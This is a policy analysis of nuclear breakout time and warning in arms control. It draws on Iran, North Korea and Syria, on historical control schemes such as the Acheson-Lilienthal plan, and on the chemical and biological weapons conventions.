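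Gambill went further and questioned whether more time was worth much. The United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb the enrichment plants, and he doubted that Iran would change its mind halfway through a dash for a bomb. He suggested that Iran might fear a prompt attack more than a long period of bargaining.

That may be true of a government certain to attack, but a short breakout time also forces it to act on weak evidence. With a year, it can check whether an alarm is real and still have time to use force. To keep both advantages, Einhorn proposed lengthening the breakout time and having Congress authorise force in advance if there was clear evidence that Iran was moving towards a weapon.

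### Why negotiators kept it

Part of the attraction was political. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the breakout timeline had been "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". Gambill quotes Samore, Obama's former adviser, as saying at the time that the administration needed a one-year figure "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies".

But the measure was also practical. The same official called it a useful framework for negotiating limits on enrichment. Negotiators could calculate the breakout time under whole packages of limits and compare them, as they did for the JCPOA. They had no similar way to trade centrifuges against a change in Iran's intentions, and they couldn't use a nuclear test to compare packages because a test either happens or doesn't.

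They could also write the result into limits that inspectors could check. Levite and Dalton warn that relying on fissile material alone can produce "very misleading assessments", but they say the measure is popular because fissile material is a bottleneck that outsiders can observe and quantify.

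## What have governments done with the warning they had?

In January 1961, while governments were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what happens after a country is caught breaking an arms control agreement. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought governments were neglecting that question. He warned that even a high chance of detection won't deter a country that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*).

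Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation, but the violator sees only a 30 percent chance that anyone will then respond effectively. The violator faces a 27 percent chance of being stopped. Perfect inspection would raise that to only 30 percent, while doubling the chance of an effective response would raise it to 54 percent.

Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) had already sorted the possible consequences into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. In the 1961 article he expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured government might drop them if they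 interfered with its other policies.

Merely restoring the military balance would not deter much either. A violator would gain an advantage if it escaped notice and would be no worse off if caught than if it had never signed. Iklé described the bargain as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Getting caught leaves the violator worse off only if the response goes beyond restoring the balance, but such a response also burdens the injured country with higher defence spending and a more dangerous arms race.

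### Where the response time goes

Response time has four parts:

response time = confirming + agreeing + deciding + acting

Confirming a violation means proving it to a standard that other governments accept. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would see as "authoritative and impartial". Forty years later, Roberts found that American evidence often failed this test. Many allies never believed the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He added that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

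Governments take longer to agree on a response when a violation threatens only some of a treaty's members. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members little interest in Iraq's. A government that acts alone can skip this stage, but it still has to decide whether the response is worth the risk, carry it out, and wait for it to work.

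Few people have estimated how long governments need to respond to a breakout. In 2015 the Bipartisan Policy Center asked how short Iran's breakout time could get before nobody could stop it. It thought a year was enough and two to three months acceptable. It put the limit at about four weeks because the JCPOA had a 30-day process for resolving disputes, so world powers would struggle to reverse a breakout that finished sooner.

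That reasoning should have produced a higher number. The process from a first complaint to restored UN sanctions took about 65 days, not counting the time needed to confirm the evidence beforehand and for the sanctions to have an effect afterwards. Four weeks is a plausible minimum only for an air strike by a government that has already decided to carry one out. The other published figures, from the few weeks Gambill allowed for bombing to Samore's year, are also estimates of what a determined government could do.

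### How long governments actually took

The intervals in three well-known cases were mostly much longer.

| Country | Warning | What followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Inspectors find discrepancies, mid-1992 | Freeze on plutonium production, October 1994 | About 2 years |
| North Korea | Expulsion of inspectors, December 2002 | Nuclear test, October 2006 | 46 months |
| Syria | Israel identifies a reactor, March 2007 | Israeli air strike, September 2007 | 6 months |
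| Iran | Exposure of Natanz, August 2002 | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | 52 months |
| Iran | Exposure of Natanz, August 2002 | JCPOA, July 2015 | Almost 13 years |

North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Samples that inspectors took at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to inspect two waste sites early in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon, but expected that this could start a war in which North Korean artillery would hit Seoul, so it negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

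According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who led the American negotiators, said sanctions played an important part in moving the North Koreans. The Security Council had only discussed sanctions at that point, so in this case the prospect of a response may have been enough.

The freeze kept about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage under IAEA monitoring for eight years. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme, and soon afterwards the United States and its partners stopped fuel oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the NPT in January 2003. By its own account, it had finished separating the plutonium from the rods by the middle of that year.

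No one could have missed this warning. It came about six months before North Korea had the material for a weapon and almost four years before its first test. Governments spent most of that time in six-country talks, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme five days after the test. More time would probably not have changed the result, because the risk to Seoul was the same in 2003 as in 1994, and Washington was about to invade Iraq. In Iklé's terms, North Korea had found a way to discourage other governments from reacting.

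Israel acted much faster in Syria. In March 2007 its intelligence service obtained photographs taken inside a building in the eastern desert. The building housed an almost finished reactor, similar in design to the one at Yongbyon. Israel showed its evidence to the United States that spring. American analysts were confident that it was a reactor but had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they could find no reprocessing plant. President Bush told Prime Minister Ehud Olmert that he could not justify an attack on that basis and proposed a diplomatic campaign. Israel bombed the building on 6 September.

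Israel took six months because it skipped one of the four stages. It confirmed the evidence to its own satisfaction, decided alone, and carried out the attack in one night. Its deadline was also the day Syria loaded fuel into the reactor, not the day Syria had enough plutonium for a first bomb, which was probably more than a year away. Once the reactor was running, an air strike could have spread radioactive material.

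The multilateral response was much slower. IAEA inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and found traces of uranium. In 2011, almost four years after the strike, the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its board referred Syria to the Security Council, which did nothing. The warning was not early either, since Syria had been building the reactor for about six years when Israel identified it.

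Iran had the longest interval of the three. An opposition group revealed the Natanz enrichment plant in August 2002, while it was still under construction. European diplomacy persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, but the suspension had collapsed by early 2006, and sanctions followed at the end of that year. By the time of the JCPOA, Iran had installed about 19,500 centrifuges. Slow construction gave governments time for a long response, but each year they took meant that a settlement would require greater concessions.

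Exposure may have affected another part of the programme more quickly. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe Iran halted work on a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts think it secretly kept important parts going, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. If the halt was real, it came within about 16 months of the revelation. American troops invaded Iraq in the same year, so it is hard to tell whether the exposure or the invasion alarmed Iran's leaders more.

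### Iran after 2018

The JCPOA initially gave governments a year of warning. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 although Iran was complying, as the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) points out. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019 and announced each step, so detection took no time.

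The table compares the Institute for Science and International Security's breakout estimates, given earlier, with the 65 days the JCPOA allowed for restoring sanctions. It assumes that inspectors notice a breakout on the first day.

| Date | Breakout time | Time left after 65 days |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | 12.4 months | 10 months |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months | 1.7 months |
| September 2021 | 1 month | None, 1 month too late |
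| February 2025 | Less than 1 week | None, almost 2 months too late |

Sanctions therefore stopped being a usable answer to a breakout sometime between early 2020 and autumn 2021. Governments knew this was coming. Britain, France and Germany opened the JCPOA's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the case to the Security Council. The Trump administration tried to trigger snapback that August, but most of the Council replied that a country that had left the deal could not do so. The Biden administration tried to negotiate a return to the deal in 2021 and 2022 but failed.

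From 2022, Iran could have produced enough material for its first bomb in about a week. It did not do so in the next three years, and American agencies knew of no decision to build a weapon. The design rule was not met at any point in that period, so something other than timely warning was holding Iran back. Iran may have feared an attack, or judged that keeping the option to build a bomb was more valuable than building one.

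In spring 2025 the second Trump administration opened new talks and gave Iran about 60 days to reach a deal. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran told the agency the same day that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later.

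Nobody had detected a breakout. Israel said it had evidence of secret work on a weapon, while American agencies still thought Iran had not decided to build one. The attackers were responding to Iran's capability and to a breakout time too short for them to count on stopping an attempt once it started. The JCPOA's negotiators had planned for a different use of warning.

### What the strikes gained

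Estimates of the damage varied widely in the first days. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported for the Associated Press that an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the setback at only a few months. That leaked assessment rested on limited information and was made with low confidence, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of years and Trump of decades, and a week later the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years, as Croucher (2026) recounts in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*.

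The later US intelligence estimates cited above imply a gain of about six months, which is closer to the leaked figure than to anything officials said in public.

These estimates start from a decision to build a bomb, so they do not get shorter as time passes. The estimate was the same in May 2026, two months into a second war, and no later estimate has become public. According to a Reuters report carried by Ynet, the new attacks had not changed it because they mostly hit conventional forces and left the highly enriched uranium where it was. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the programme, thought the material was probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs.

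The real delay could be longer than the agencies think. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and Albright argues that such killings can destroy practical know-how, though not knowledge. He says they make it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

### Snapback in use

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback by notifying the Security Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. They offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran did not meet their conditions. Votes to continue or extend the sanctions relief failed, and the old UN sanctions returned at the end of September.

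The mechanism took 30 days and worked as its drafters intended, since Russia and China could not veto the result. But the Europeans used it more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits, so the procedure accounted for less than 2 percent of the response time. The drafters had no way to shorten the time each government took to decide.

By then the sanctions were also poorly suited to the problem. Russia and China called the reimposition invalid and said they would not enforce the measures. The Europeans had threatened sanctions to get inspectors back, but when the sanctions returned, Iran declared that its September arrangement with the IAEA for resuming inspections no longer applied.

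### War, a memorandum and a missing stockpile

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during nuclear negotiations. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in April and then a 14-paragraph memorandum, which the two presidents signed on 17 June.

The nuclear part contained few commitments. Iran repeated its promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and both sides agreed that it would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. They left enrichment and everything else to a final deal, to be negotiated within 60 days (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). They did not agree on whether inspections would resume. On 24 June, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections "will indeed take place", while an Iranian deputy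 foreign minister said there was no plan for access to the bombed sites.

The ceasefire broke down within two weeks over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on two vessels and retaliated, and by mid-July Trump had told Congress that the United States was back at war. Takeyh (2026) argues in *Trump's Iran Deal May Be Over* that control of the strait now matters more to Tehran than its nuclear programme, and that the nuclear question can therefore be resolved. If so, a dispute over tolls and tankers was delaying the response to a nuclear danger, and breakout estimates don't account for that kind of delay.

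In November the IAEA told its members that it could not verify Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium. It also did not know the Isfahan enrichment plant's "exact location, status for safeguards purposes or whether it contains nuclear material". Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but Iran had not let them into any of the bombed sites since the June 2025 war, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran refused to discuss more while Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about the programme.

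The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that Iran had no technical reason to keep inspectors out, and that the agency had lost track of Iran's stockpile for a year and a half (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

Outside analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security estimate that 265 to 287 kg of the uranium is buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kg may be at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of a diver's air tank. American agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, which satellites and other sensors monitor continuously.

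A settlement looked distant in early December, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes. Croucher reported in *Trump says no Iran deal* (2026) that Qatar had proposed a two-day exchange in which Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed sites while Washington lifted its naval blockade and released some frozen funds. Trump replied that the United States did not need a deal, and repeated this on 2 December (Benari, *Trump: US no longer seeking an agreement with Iran*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to present Katz with Iran assessment* reported that the White House was relying on sanctions, while Israeli leaders wanted to consider an attack before Iran rebuilt its air defences and missiles.

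### Did the warning work?

On one reading, the warning worked in Iran's case. Outsiders watched Iran approach a bomb, Israel and the United States attacked before it had one, and it still doesn't appear to have one. Stephen N R writes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that no verified evidence shows Iran has used the absence of inspectors to move closer. The strikes also lengthened Iran's path to a bomb by about six months.

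This reading is weakened by the fact that Iran had already gone three years without breaking out, though it could have done so in about a week. Nobody can show that it was about to break out in June 2025. The attacks may have prevented a bomb or interrupted a stalemate, and the facts are consistent with both.

On the other reading, the attacks destroyed the means of getting any further warning. The IAEA could state, to the nearest tenth of a kilogram, how much uranium enriched to 60 percent Iran had on the day of the first strike. Since then it has been unable to say anything about that stock. A rough calculation of how much this matters starts from the assumption that, before the strikes, inspectors would have noticed a move towards a bomb within one month, the IAEA's goal for this material.

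| | Before June 2025 | After, detection in 1 month | After, detection in 7 months | After, detection in 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a bomb | 3–6 months | 9–12 months | 9–12 months | 9–12 months |
| Warning time | 2–5 months | 8–11 months | 2–5 months | At most 2 months |

The strikes increased warning time only if others would now notice a new effort within seven months; otherwise, governments have less warning than before.

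Evidence on current detection time is mixed. Ben-Yishai (2026) reports in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* that Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, since autumn 2025. Bermudez (2026) found in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* that satellite images show more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier year. If Iran tried to dig out the Isfahan cylinders, someone would probably see it.

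But the location of the Isfahan enrichment plant has been publicly unknown for 17 months. Another buried site, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain, became public only in late November 2026, although construction had been visible since December 2025. It may be a missile base, but an analyst said it was too early to know (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). Intelligence agencies may have found both sites long ago without saying so.

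The loss of inspectors has clearly lengthened the time it takes to confirm suspected nuclear work. Satellites can show trucks and tunnel entrances but not what is happening inside. Ben-Yishai writes that an attack on Pickaxe Mountain would require proof of nuclear activity there. An inspector with a sampling cloth could once have supplied that proof in a routine visit. Governments must now either wait for proof that may never come or bomb on suspicion.

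Defenders of the strikes can fairly reply that Iran shut the inspectors out despite its legal duty to admit them, and the IAEA says it could return at short notice. Monitoring had also been shrinking for years before the strikes. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed many of the agency's cameras in 2022. But those steps followed the American withdrawal from the JCPOA, and Iran barred visits to the damaged sites after the bombing. A government that plans an attack should expect inspectors to lose access, whoever is to blame.

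For the design rule, the second reading is therefore the stronger one. The six months were a one-time gain, and they shrink as Iran rebuilds underground. The uncertainty grows with each month that nobody counts the uranium. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that the war may also have strengthened the argument inside Iran for a weapon, and warning matters most when a state has decided to build one.

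### What so few cases can show

Three countries are far too few to estimate how often warning leads to a successful response. Governments did not succeed in every case, but even three successes in three independent cases would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 37 percent, at the usual 5 percent threshold.

The cases are also unrepresentative, because all three states were hostile to the United States. Under American pressure, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a reprocessing plant in the 1970s, and Taiwan closed down a secret programme in 1988. The pressure worked quickly and with little effort because both governments depended on Washington for their defence. The cases would also leave out any state that never began a programme because it feared detection.

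Air strikes have also had different results, so they set no single precedent. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its bombed reactor. Iraq formally decided to enrich uranium in secret a few months after Israel bombed its Osiraq reactor in 1981, and Iran has dug deeper underground.

North Korea alone is enough to show that years of unambiguous warning don't guarantee a response. Governments can act quickly once they decide to. The Syrian raid took a night, the June 2025 war 12 days and the return of UN sanctions 30 days. Nearly all of the delay came earlier, while governments were confirming, agreeing and deciding. A longer breakout time gives them more room for those stages but doesn't ensure that they reach a decision.

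It is less clear whether governments would decide faster if they had to. Israel did in 2007, when the Syrian reactor was close to starting, and Trump's 60-day limit in 2025 also led to a faster decision. Governments faced a deadline too when North Korea expelled the inspectors, about six months before it had the plutonium, but they let the deadline pass.

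## What did regimes do where warning was always too short?

The JCPOA's negotiators could lengthen a short breakout time to about a year by limiting centrifuges and uranium. Earlier designers of arms control sometimes could not do this, because the activity that worried them was legal and only days or weeks from producing a weapon. Few of them tried to solve the problem with faster inspection.

### Making the seizure the alarm

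In January 1946, the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, and their expert on the bomb was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published their plan as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, now better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

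The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but concluded unanimously that inspecting nationally owned plants could never be enough. Making fuel and making bombs involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with its material. One large enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as accounts and instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people trying to deceive them, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

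The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run everything dangerous, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Governments and companies could do safer work under licence. Inspectors would no longer need to prove a motive, because a uranium mine opened by anyone other than the Authority would be a "red light", whatever its owner said it was for. International ownership would therefore remove most of the confirming stage from response time. If a government seized one of the Authority's plants, the Authority's staff would detect it immediately because they would be working there.

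The consultants did not think UN guards could prevent a government from seizing the plants and stockpiles on its territory. They wanted them spread among nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could do the same on theirs. They called a seizure an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal" and estimated that the violator would then need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to influence the outcome of a war.

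The 1946 estimate sounds like the JCPOA's one year, but it ended with a militarily important number of finished weapons, a much later stage than the JCPOA's material for one bomb. The first bomb would therefore have come before the estimated time was up. The planned response also differed, in that each threatened nation could start arming itself at once, without waiting for others to agree on sanctions or an attack. However, this protected only countries that had plants to take over.

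The estimate also relied on small stockpiles and on "denaturing", mixing nuclear material with other isotopes to make it unsuitable for weapons. Within a month, the State Department lowered expectations of denaturing in a press release that appears in Sokolski's *Early International Nuclear Controls*. A state that first had to build plants to reverse denaturing would probably need one to three years to produce a significant number of bombs. If it already had the plants, it would need only some months. The year of warning therefore depended on nobody having a secret plant.

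### Why the plan failed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan at the United Nations. The consultants had left enforcement out of the plan to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

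Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban nuclear weapons, including the American ones, and only then discuss how to check compliance. He also refused to give up the veto. The United States would not surrender its bombs before controls were in place, because it had sent most of its army home while Soviet troops remained in Europe. On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

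The plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's clause on the veto. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts from Soviet documents. He did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after Americans criticised the Soviet position for lacking one. But forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

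The schedule gave Moscow another reason to refuse. The Authority's first major task would have been to take control of the world's uranium, while American bombs and plants stayed in the United States for some years. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down in the meantime, and Soviet readers could draw the same conclusion. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

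A weaker version of international ownership survived in western Europe. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, has formally owned its members' civilian fissile material since 1958. But France insisted on remaining free to build weapons, and Britain stayed out until 1973, partly to protect its own weapons programme (Ozga 2001, *The Principles of Nuclear Control*).

### Close to a bomb without breaking a rule

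Elsewhere, governments came to rely on inspecting nationally owned plants, an approach the consultants had rejected. From the 1950s the United States also promoted civilian nuclear technology abroad. By the 1970s many countries planned to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel and burn it in their power stations.

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked these plans in a 1976 essay, *Spreading the Bomb Without Quite Breaking the Rules*, which Sokolski (2010) reprints in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. He warned that over the next ten years or so, many countries could come "within hours of a bomb" without plainly violating their promise not to make one. Some could already be closer to exploding a plutonium weapon than the United States had been in spring 1947, when the world regarded it as the only nuclear power.

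Inspectors, he argues, look for the diversion of material from civilian use. A state that separates plutonium and stores it as future fuel has diverted nothing. The agreements on nuclear trade also did not forbid it to study the design of a weapon or test the non-nuclear parts. The violation begins only when the state takes the plutonium for a weapon, and by then it has finished nearly all the work. Its leaders need not have planned a bomb from the start. They can decide to build one in a crisis, when neighbours are already nervous about the stockpile.

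By the IAEA's conversion times, governments would have at most three weeks to respond to a diversion of separated plutonium, even if inspectors noticed it on the first day. The JCPOA's snapback procedure took about three times as long. Wohlstetter concluded that no inspection system could safeguard separated plutonium, because a safeguard has to provide timely warning.

American policy had made matters worse. Between 1968 and 1976, the United States exported 104 kg of separated plutonium to Japan and 349 kg to West Germany for research. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per bomb, that was enough for 13 bombs in Japan and 43 in West Germany.

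Wohlstetter wanted governments to ban any activity too close to a bomb for adequate warning. If separating plutonium is banned, a state breaks the rules when it builds or starts up a separation plant. The violation then begins months or years before the state has a bomb, and inspectors have something to detect.

The nuclear industry objected that uranium was scarce and that the future of nuclear power depended on plutonium. Wohlstetter answered that even free plutonium separation would change the price of nuclear electricity by only 1 or 2 percent. He also thought the shortage came from inflated forecasts. In 1970 American officials had expected U.S. nuclear capacity to reach 300 gigawatts by 1985, but by 1976 they expected 145 at most.

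The objection that buyers would go to another supplier was harder to answer. American pressure had worked on South Korea, a dependent ally, but by the time Wohlstetter wrote, the United States had failed to stop France from selling a separation plant to Pakistan, or West Germany from selling enrichment and separation plants to Brazil.

Sokolski argues that the NPT already allows governments to draw the line where Wohlstetter wanted it, because members must exercise their right to peaceful nuclear energy in line with their promise not to make weapons. He reasons that if inspectors can't detect the misuse of an activity in time, the treaty need not protect that activity as peaceful. He points out that governments have reinterpreted the treaty before. Article V promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, and it fell out of use once such explosions proved uneconomic and looked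 like cover for weapons tests.

Most governments don't accept this reading. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that countries without fuel-making plants agree not to build them in return for a guaranteed supply of fuel, Australia, Canada, Argentina, South Africa, Jordan and Iran were among those that refused. Their objection is understandable, since the rule would have limited such plants to states that already had them.

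### Could trust replace warning?

The US Congress adopted part of Wohlstetter's argument in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The United States had sold reactor fuel to many countries and often had a right to approve what they did with it after use. Under the Act, officials may let a country separate plutonium from this fuel, or receive more than 500 grams of the plutonium, only if this would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would get "timely warning" of a diversion, "well in advance" of when a state without nuclear weapons could turn the material into a bomb.

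Senator John Glenn, one of the Act's main sponsors, said that no part of it mattered more for preventing proliferation, as Greenberg (2019) recounts in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*. Glenn later asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether officials were applying the test properly. GAO's *B-219816* (1988) sets out a method by Leonard Weiss, a Senate staff member:

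warning time = conversion time − detection time

A warning is timely if warning time is longer than "reaction time", which Weiss defined as the time needed for an effective diplomatic response. This is the design rule given at the start of this report, with conversion time in place of breakout time.

Separated plutonium fails this test badly, because the IAEA's one-month detection goal is longer than the conversion time. If officials had applied Weiss's formula strictly, they could almost never have approved separated plutonium for a country without nuclear weapons. The dispute over how to read the test was therefore about whether Congress had nearly banned such approvals.

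In the first two cases under the Act, the Reagan administration let Switzerland and Japan receive plutonium that France had separated for them. Its reports to Congress cited the countries' "non-proliferation credentials" and IAEA safeguards but did not properly analyse how much warning the United States would have. Glenn argued that friendship with Washington had nothing to do with how fast a country could make a bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, agreed that timely warning was essentially a technical matter and that political factors should count only in the broader judgment of risk.

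Both sides accepted that conversion time was technical and reaction time was political, so their disagreement was limited to detection time. One can reasonably argue that politics matters to detection time, because an open, allied government would probably show signs of changing course before it diverted any plutonium. GAO decided that officials could lawfully consider political factors, but not as a substitute for a technical assessment. It also found that the thin reports on Switzerland and Japan did not meet Congress's intent.

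The administration had also begun to give some countries approval decades in advance. In the same opinion, GAO accepted 30-year consents for Sweden, Norway and Finland to send used fuel to Britain or France, which already had nuclear weapons. It was more doubtful about consents that would put separated plutonium in countries without nuclear weapons.

An agreement with Japan raised that problem. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Testimony*, the State and Energy Departments supported the agreement, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Caspar Weinberger, a former defense secretary, opposed it. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Make US-Japanese Nuclear Cooperation Stable Again*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked for a renegotiation and GAO rejected the administration's claim to be complying with the law, but the administration went ahead.

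Greenberg argues that nobody can judge today whether separating plutonium in 30 years' time will increase the risk of proliferation. A House committee similarly warned in 1977 that a "sudden political shock" might push a state with usable material to build a bomb. This uncertainty is a strong objection to long consents. Trust in Japan may have been justified, since Japan has not built a bomb, but a warning rule is meant for cases where trust turns out to be wrong.

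According to Greenberg, successive administrations had given up nearly all American control over reprocessing in Japan and the Euratom countries by 1996. Wohlstetter's broader aim of limiting commercial reprocessing was more fully achieved. The United States abandoned commercial reprocessing, and most countries never started it, largely because fresh uranium stayed cheap. Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons that still has a commercial-scale reprocessing programme.

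### Chemical weapons

Governments could discourage plutonium separation because few power companies needed it, but they could not do the same with the chemical industry. Many countries have ordinary chemical plants that can switch quickly to weapons production. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, could not count on months of warning, so they combined four measures.

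The convention bans all chemical weapons for everyone, with no equivalent of the NPT's five recognised nuclear powers. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. The 1946 consultants had wanted to avoid judging purposes, but chemicals make that impossible. Chlorine, for example, disinfects water and has also been used as a weapon.

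The convention also caps stocks of the chemicals that pose the greatest danger and have few civilian uses. A member may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, even for research, medicine or work on protection. That is too little for a large military campaign, so a violator would have to produce more. Like the JCPOA's 300 kg limit on enriched uranium, the cap prevents a state from doing most of the work in advance. Companies that handle more common chemicals of concern must declare them above certain amounts and accept routine inspections.

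If one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspects another of violating it, it can demand a challenge inspection at any site. The inspectors have to give only 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, and they must get inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of arriving. The whole process takes up to about five days, compared with 24 days for a disputed site under the JCPOA. The inspected state can protect unrelated secrets, but it can't refuse the inspection. The convention's executive council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

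The last measure is protection, which reduces what a violator gains from a surprise attack. Members may keep developing masks, suits, detectors and antidotes, and they promise to help one another after an attack. Suppose a state can switch a plant to weapons in three weeks and inspectors get in five days after it starts. Governments then have 16 days, too few for sanctions to work. An army that already has protective equipment needs only minutes to put it on, though protection does much less for civilians.

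By July 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons, about 72,000 tonnes of agent. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A request amounts to a public accusation, and it would embarrass the accuser if inspectors found nothing. The procedure solved the problem of access, but a government still had to decide to use it.

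Syria shows how weak the response to a violation can be. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up the stocks it declared. International investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base within three days of the deadliest attack that year, but the convention's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

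### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection system. Quantity limits would help little, because a small sample of a living agent can be grown into a large stock. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining, and Russia's president acknowledged it only in 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection agreement, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. A member can complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its allies may have a veto.

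### Comparing the four designs

| Design | What it gave up | What it needed from states | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership, 1946 | National control of uranium mines and dangerous plants | The United States had to hand over its bombs and the Soviet Union had to stop building one | States never adopted it |
| No separated plutonium, 1970s | A possible reactor fuel | Suppliers had to refuse even friendly buyers | Washington made exceptions for allies, but few other countries separated plutonium |
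| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | All chemical weapons and some industrial privacy | Members had to open their plants and be willing to accuse one another | Members destroyed their declared stocks, but Syria used sarin again |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | All biological weapons, without a means of checking | Members had to keep their word | Most probably complied, but the Soviet Union cheated for years |

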